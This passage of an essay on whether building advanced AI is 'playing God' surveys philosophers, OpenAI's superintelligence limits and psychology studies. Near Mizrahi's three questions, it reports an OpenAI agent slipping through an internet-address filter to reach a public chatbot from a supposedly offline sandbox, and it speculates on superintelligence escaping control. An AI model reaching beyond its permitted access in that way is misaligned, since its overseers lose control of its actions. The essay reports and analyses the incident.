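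Metzinger argues that a system can suffer only if it meets several conditions, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. Engineers might therefore prevent suffering by blocking any one of these conditions. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether a machine could get the practical benefit of suffering, which helps to regulate behaviour, without feeling any, but raises doubts about whether this can be done. Metzinger also admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

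This is a secular charge of overreach in which the victims are the makers' own creations. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error, like asking how much a number weighs. If machines are the wrong kind of thing to suffer, there is nothing to ban. But showing that they are would seem to require a theory of consciousness, which Metzinger says nobody has, and his argument needs only a serious possibility that machines could suffer. The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem for his proposal. A company that sincerely believes its chatbot feels nothing is not knowingly risking anything, so the ban could miss the companies most likely to cause suffering.

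Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, start from the situation Metzinger wants to prevent, in which someone has built a machine with humanlike reason, joy and suffering. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they argue that one being deserves more consideration than another only if there is a relevant difference between them. In their view, being made of silicon is not a relevant difference unless it affects how a being thinks, feels or relates to others. Some possible AIs would not differ from people in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration.

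They then argue that the makers would owe such a machine more than they owe a human stranger. Schwitzgebel's later lecture, *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* (2019), explains that the makers are responsible for the machine's existence and so owe it something like a parent's care. The makers cannot excuse neglect by saying that it would not exist without them. In one of Schwitzgebel and Garza's examples, a robot's owner decides to stop paying for its upkeep because he would rather have a magazine subscription. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend the idea to artificial life in general and add a comparison to a pet and its owner, which suits simpler creatures better.

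This is a secular form of the abandonment charge. Schwitzgebel and Garza open their paper with the plea of Frankenstein's creature to the man who deserted it, and they compare the makers' duties to those of "god to creature". This reverses the usual objection. On their view, the makers would stand in something like God's position and would have duties because of it, so the complaint would be against people who played God badly.

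A writer in MIT Technology Review replied that parents care for their children out of deep, hormonal impulse rather than philosophical principle, so the comparison gives engineers no special duty to robots. That may be right about where the feeling comes from, but courts order fathers who feel nothing for their children to support them, and few people think the courts are wrong to do so. People also accept special duties where no instinct is involved. For example, someone who knocks a stranger into a lake has a stronger duty to pull him out than a passer-by does.

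### Two essays on godlike AI

Gregory Kaebnick is director of research at The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. In *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, a 2026 essay for the center on Pope Leo's encyclical, he discusses a founder of AGI House, a group home for AI developers, who had told a reporter that AI "displaces God". Kaebnick asks whether people could still regulate an AI that had replaced God.

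He borrows the question from Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether good things are good because God chooses them, or God chooses them because they are good. A believer can refuse to answer on the grounds that God and goodness are inseparable. Nobody can say that about AI and goodness, because it is easy to imagine an AI choosing something terrible. An AI's choices would not make anything good, so people could still judge it and demand regulation, however powerful it became.

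The AGI House founder had predicted that AI would achieve what many religions say their deities can achieve. Kaebnick's argument shows that being "godlike" in this sense means having power, which does not imply goodness. He argues against blind acceptance, the secular equivalent of idolatry, and his argument works whether or not God exists. It is much less effective against overreach, because people may be entitled to regulate a superintelligence and still be unable to.

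James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of godlike machines serves the companies that build AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, he says that AI executives warn of such a machine while racing to make one, which lets them pose as reluctant guardians whom humanity cannot do without, attract investment and avoid oversight. He argues that this also distracts governments from existing harms, such as the software that directs Amazon's warehouse workers, and that people stop asking whether anyone should build superintelligence once executives have persuaded them it is inevitable.

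Later events have weakened part of this case. O'Sullivan treated superintelligence as speculation and pointed out that, since the middle of the last century, researchers had been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. Less than a year after he wrote, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had defeated mathematicians since 1859, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described a mathematical world in disarray. O'Sullivan's point about who profits does not depend on when human-level AI arrives. But a warning can be both profitable and true, and his explanation fits Altman better than Benanti, who has no AI company to promote.

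### OpenAI's answer

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their commitment that they would rather never build superintelligence than do so in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

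Their reasoning is close to what Hogarth wrote in 2023. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes them as saying that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In 2023, though, Altman and Brockman had defended building superintelligence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which they wrote with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, argued that it would lead to a much better world and that stopping it would be risky and difficult.

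So they have now conceded the principle behind the charge of overreach, that nobody should build what people cannot control. They also accept that society must decide how far superintelligence should surpass people, which grants much of the Statement's point about consent. But they still think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. As Constantin observes, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The Statement would forbid superintelligence until its conditions were met, while OpenAI's plan would let companies advance one threshold at a time.

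Landymore reports that Anthropic took a more definite step the same day, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This was a small slowdown of the kind Pope Leo had asked for in May.

Altman and Brockman's promise does not answer the charges of usurpation or idolatry, since neither depends on whether humans stay in control. It does not answer the charge of abandonment either, because both of their principles protect people and would do nothing for a machine that could suffer.

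Better control might even make things worse for such a machine. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry that makers will be tempted to build humanlike AI that wants to "cheerfully sacrifice itself" for their benefit. Unlike Frankenstein's creature, such an AI would never complain, and it would be easy to control.

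## Whether "playing God" is an argument

The religious leaders who wrote to President Carter in June 1980 used the phrase "play God" once, in a letter mostly about government. Claire Randall of the National Council of Churches, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference pointed out that a regulator can withdraw a dangerous chemical but not an organism that breeds. They doubted that companies would put the profit motive aside and complained that no public body was overseeing the work properly. They wanted regulation and did not ask for a ban.

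Carter's science adviser passed the three organizations' concerns to the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, which replied at length in *Splicing Life* (1982). The Commission first asked the organizations what was specifically religious about their worry. The theologians the organizations appointed answered with a version of co-creation, and none argued that splicing genes was wrong in itself.

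The Commission then distinguished several meanings of the phrase. Some people use it to express awe at how close scientists are to understanding how life works, which is not an objection. Others mean that scientists are interfering with nature. If that means changing nature, it applies to everything people do, including prescribing spectacles. If it means breaking natural laws, it applies to nothing, gene splicing included. A critic who means that gene splicing goes against God's purposes has to give a reason for thinking so, and the theologians had given none. Breeders already cross the boundary between species when they produce mules.

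The remaining worry was that people lack the knowledge or wisdom to deal with the consequences. The Commission recognized that, on this charge of overreach, gene splicing would be wrong only because of its possible consequences, not in itself. It still thought the warning worth having. *Splicing Life* later describes the phrase "playing God" as a reminder that people will some day suffer if they "underestimate their own ignorance and fallibility".

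The Commission also took seriously the worry that engineers might mix human and animal genes to produce a class of virtual slaves. It noted that the intelligence and sensitivity that made such creatures useful would also make it harder to justify using them. Schwitzgebel and Garza's cheerful, self-sacrificing AI raises the same problem. The Commission recommended serious study, but did not expect anyone to be able to make such hybrids in the foreseeable future.

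### The case against the phrase

In May 2010 newspapers asked whether the American geneticist Craig Venter, who had just announced a synthetic genome, was playing God. A few days later the British science writer Philip Ball replied in *Prospect* magazine that the phrase was a meaningless and dangerous cliché. Moti Mizrahi quotes him in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card* as saying that people mouth it mindlessly.

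Calling the phrase "meaningless" is too strong, though the description fits many headlines. In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (2019), the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young adapt their definition from the same article, where Ball writes of humans "assuming powers beyond our station or our ability to control". The phrase can therefore mean usurpation, which is taking powers beyond our station, or overreach, which is taking powers beyond our control. This ambiguity makes for bad headlines, but a listener can ask which one the speaker means.

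The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters argues that the charge has no place in Christian theology. In a passage that Massimiliano Simons quotes in *Playing God*, Peters reasons that people who accuse scientists of playing God are accusing them of violating something sacred, namely nature. This is an odd position for a Christian, since in the Bible nature is God's creation and not itself divine. Peters would rather ask whether a technology serves the good and makes people more able to love. Mizrahi replies that the worry goes back to the Hebrew Bible, because people may abuse the authority God gave them over nature. Peters could accept that, since abusing an authority is different from stealing one. His criticism works well against a Christian charge of usurpation, but it does not affect the charge of idolatry, for which *Antiqua et Nova* could cite plenty of scripture, or the Islamic law on images.

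John Weckert, a philosopher of technology, is harder to answer because he begins with a sensible reading of the phrase. People play God, he suggests, when they extend their control so far that they can no longer make competent decisions about what they control. On that reading, the objection depends entirely on consequences, so the phrase adds nothing to cost-benefit analysis or to the precautionary principle of avoiding grave risks even without proof of harm. Weckert concludes that a secular critic could drop the phrase and lose nothing. The Commission came close to saying this in 1982, in milder terms.

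Some people accept the "playing God" label. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, once asked who was going to play God if scientists didn't. Ben Bayer, a philosopher at the Ayn Rand Institute, takes a similar view of AI in *If Creating AI Is ‘Playing God,’ Make the Most of It*, published in New Ideal. He was answering the columnist Peggy Noonan, who had written that the people creating AI want to be God, possibly without knowing it. Bayer objects that she has no real evidence about their unconscious desires. He recalls that religious critics once opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they believed God had ordained the pain, and argues that gaining control over nature is "the human way of life".

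This is a good reply to anyone who objects to control as such, but Bayer's example of a disaster weakens it. Walter Freeman promoted lobotomies for mental illness across the United States, despite poor results and without the relevant surgical expertise, and hundreds of people died. Bayer says Freeman's problem was ignorance, not playing God, but for anyone who uses "playing God" to mean overreach, these are the same fault. Bayer also praises people for gaining control, while critics of superintelligence fear that people will lose it.

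If using a technology can be playing God, perhaps withholding one can be too. According to Simons, the phrase entered these debates through medicine, where doctors had to decide which patients would get scarce treatment. The Commission thought that rejecting gene splicing, which might cure hereditary diseases, would itself raise serious ethical problems. Mizrahi asks whether scientists would be playing God if they left mosquitoes alone when they could modify them to no longer infect people. He thinks not, because people commonly use the phrase for doing something rather than allowing it to happen, and he cites Peters's remark that it means changing nature.

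But Mizrahi wants to replace that definition with his own, under which people play God when they pretend to have God's power, knowledge and goodness. Officials who forbid a cure because they are certain the world is better off without it are pretending to know more than they do. So the charge can apply to banning a technology as well as to developing it, though it applies less easily to a conditional ban such as the one in the Statement on Superintelligence.

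### Mizrahi's three questions

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady had already shown how an atheist could use the phrase. According to Simons, Coady suggests thinking of the attributes God would have if God existed, and objecting to people who act as though they had those attributes. Coady defends the phrase only in part, because he also insists that the accusation must refer to something more specific than ordinary wrongdoing.

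Mizrahi turns this idea into a form of argument. By definition, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, so no technology could escape God's control, surprise God or tempt God to misuse it. People who play God pretend that the same is true of them. The argument has two premises: we should not play God, and using this technology amounts to playing God. It follows that we should not use it. To test the second premise, Mizrahi asks three questions:

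1. Could the technology get out of human control?
2. Could it have consequences that people do not foresee?
3. Could people misuse or abuse it?

The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument. The answers also suggest a remedy, which is laws if people might misuse the technology and safety engineering if it might escape.

For superintelligence, the answer to the first question looks like yes. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task that was supposed to use only an offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how the agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the reasoned argument that the system was safe to run, had assumed this could not happen. It stopped the run and later paused all other training and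 evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that the pause had ended on 1 October and that a central system could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

That agent was not a superintelligence, and OpenAI stopped it. But a system far better than its engineers at finding such gaps would presumably find more of them, and it might wait less than 35 seconds before acting.

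The second answer is also yes, because anyone who could foresee everything a superintelligence would do would have to be about as clever as it was. The third answer is yes too. Mizrahi quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who called AI's potential for abuse "a fascist's dream", and a more capable system would be even more useful to a fascist if it obeyed. Counting the yes answers hides the fact that engineers who solve the control problem may make misuse easier, because a tyrant cannot use a machine that nobody can control.

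If the answer to all three questions is yes, Mizrahi would conclude that people should not use superintelligence until they better understand how it could go wrong. This is close to the demand in the Statement for scientific consensus on safety.

The answer to all three questions is also yes for fire. It spreads, its first users could not have foreseen what it would do to the air of cities, and arsonists misuse it. The answers are nearly the same for cars and anaesthetics. "Could" is such a low standard that almost any useful technology meets it.

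Mizrahi's first defence is that the argument is defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn its conclusion, and that it comes in degrees. Neither point distinguishes fire from superintelligence, because both score three out of three. Ranking them requires asking how likely each failure is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it, which are questions of ordinary risk assessment, as Weckert said. Fire's benefits might defeat the argument against it, but weighing them against its dangers is cost-benefit analysis.

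He also denies that his argument is about consequences. He says an argument from bad consequences concerns cause and effect and tells people what is practical given their goals, while his own is moral and rests on the difference between human beings and God. But people often make moral arguments from consequences, and the word "consequences" appears in one of his three questions. Suppose a new kind of moss escaped from every garden where people planted it and did no harm. The answer to his question about control would be yes, but nobody would have done wrong by planting it. The comparison with God explains why people cannot rule out a disaster, but using the technology is wrong because a disaster is possible.

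We can save part of Mizrahi's idea by taking the word "pretend" more seriously than he does in his questions. If a system might escape, a company that dismisses the possibility is pretending to be all-powerful, but one that acknowledges it, tests its defences and stops when they fail is not. The charge is then about how the makers behave, and evidence can support or refute it. OpenAI's false assumption about internet access was a mistake, and its public admission of that mistake counts against a charge of pretence.

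This version of the charge also points to overconfidence, which a cost-benefit analysis can miss because people who overrate their own knowledge will put bad numbers into it. A careful analyst would allow for overconfidence anyway, so Weckert is right that the phrase adds no new premise, though it may still accurately describe a careless analyst.

### Lines between persons and things

Many people who use the phrase mean something other than overreach. Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, observed that people think playing God is wrong in itself, whether or not it harms anyone, but he found it deeply unclear what they were forbidding. He argued, in an explanation Simons discusses, that morality depends on a boundary between what people choose and what they have to accept, which he called the spine of our ethics. On his account, when a new technology moves this boundary, people become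 unsure what is right and wrong.

Nobody blames parents for genes they could not choose, for example, but once parents can choose, they may have to justify whatever they do, including not intervening. An engineer who could build minds would have to decide what those minds wanted and whether they could suffer, decisions no parent has ever faced. Dworkin's account explains the fear of playing God well, but it shows only that people who took on these new choices would be responsible for much more, not that they would be wrong to take them on.

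Simons thinks that "playing God" is a symbolic argument, meaning that it defends the distinctions people use to organize their society. Nature often changes gradually where a society needs a sharp line. Disputes about brain death show that there is a grey area between life and death, but a family still has to know when to hold a funeral. The line between persons and things is similar. Simons argues that no amount of extra information would settle where these lines belong, so societies settle it by convention. He therefore disagrees with Mizrahi, who supposes the problem is that humans know less than God would. Religion has traditionally made the conventions seem to come from outside society, which discouraged people from endlessly contesting them. On this account, scientists play God when they cross or erase such a line and so claim an authority to redraw it that science cannot give them.

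Simons's account fits artificial minds better than most of the technologies he discusses. A machine that might be conscious is not clearly a person or a thing, but a court would have to decide whether its owner could delete it. The account also lets someone with no religion accuse the machine's makers of usurping the authority to decide who counts as a person.

The old line may not be worth keeping. Slave-owning societies also drew a line between persons and property, and they were right to give it up. Simons allows people to criticize one distinction by appealing to another, but then anyone who objects to artificial minds needs a reason for defending this particular line.

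Simons also thinks people give up such distinctions through something like a religious conversion, and seldom because of a proof. He advises scientists to tell different stories about their work, and notes that those who call it "Creation 2.0" can hardly be surprised by the response. This is probably good advice for persuading people, but a good story could persuade them to accept a dangerous technology as easily as a safe one.

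### What the public objects to

Mizrahi describes how people ought to use the phrase and leaves it to others to study actual usage. Waytz and Young did so in seven studies, all in the United States. In the first, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The correlation was -0.50, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship, so procedures that one group saw as playing God tended to strike the other as less morally acceptable. The figure compares only 19 pairs of averages, so it is less precise than a sample of 164 people might suggest.

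In the second study, the same 365 people gave both ratings. The correlation between the two ratings was -0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously, -0.45 for genetically modified organisms, -0.43 for childhood vaccines and -0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change.

These correlations cannot show which judgement came first. Someone may call vaccines playing God because they already dislike them, as Waytz and Young acknowledge. In the second study, the definition of playing God included interfering in matters beyond the "(appropriate)" sphere of human influence, so anyone who agreed that it described vaccination had already partly condemned vaccination.

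Waytz and Young measured people's general aversion to playing God. Those who scored higher wanted to give less money to the US National Science Foundation and more to the Defense Department, and they donated slightly less to stem-cell research. Religious belief did not explain most of these results. In Nautilus, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo cites two national surveys in which 35 to 49 per cent of people who did not believe in God agreed that humans should respect nature because God created it. But these unbelievers made up only 2 or 3 per cent of about 2,800 respondents, and a few may have meant only that they respected nature.

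The sixth study, in two parts, tested whether novelty matters. In the first part, 494 participants read about two unnamed scientific procedures, an established one with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. The second part repeated this with 903 people, about half of whom read instead about an old and a new way of sentencing drug offenders. The table gives Waytz and Young's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

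| | Playing God: new | Playing God: established | Acceptable: new | Acceptable: established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, first part | 3.36 | 3.09 | 5.08 | 5.26 |
| Science, second part | 3.77 | 3.51 | 4.98 | 5.21 |
| Sentencing, second part | 2.64 | 2.66 | 4.96 | 4.70 |

The differences are small, but they don't fit Mizrahi's reading well. In science, people thought the procedure that the researchers had described as safer involved more playing God, and they found it less acceptable. In sentencing, they preferred the new method. This fits Simons's view better, since people seem to object to novelty mainly where they think humans are not in charge. A sceptical participant might also have doubted that anyone could know a new procedure was safer, which would be a reasonable worry about overreach.

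In their seventh study, Waytz and Young asked 890 people to write about a time when they had played God, a time when someone they knew had, or a time when they had cooked a meal. Everyone then rated how acceptable they found the 19 procedures from the first study. The average rating was 4.06 and 4.04 in the two playing-God groups and 3.82 in the cooking group. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

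But Waytz and Young left out anyone who could not produce an example, which left 217 and 208 people in the playing-God groups and 318 in the cooking group. The people most averse to playing God may have been the least able to think of a time they had done it, and excluding them would have raised the scores. The researchers checked the imbalance and found that it did not account for the result. They suggest that the reminders made playing God seem less novel.

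If much of the aversion comes from novelty, the aversion is an unreliable guide to danger. Lombrozo discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that "do not play God" is a moral rule of thumb, and suggests that it might be useful where people intervene in complex systems they do not understand. The rule helps only if people feel uneasy about what is actually unknown. When the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in 1978, critics accused the doctors of playing God. More than eight million such births have followed, and people grew used to the technology as evidence of its safety accumulated. People who use a chatbot every day may also grow used to AI, even if the systems behind it are becoming harder to control.
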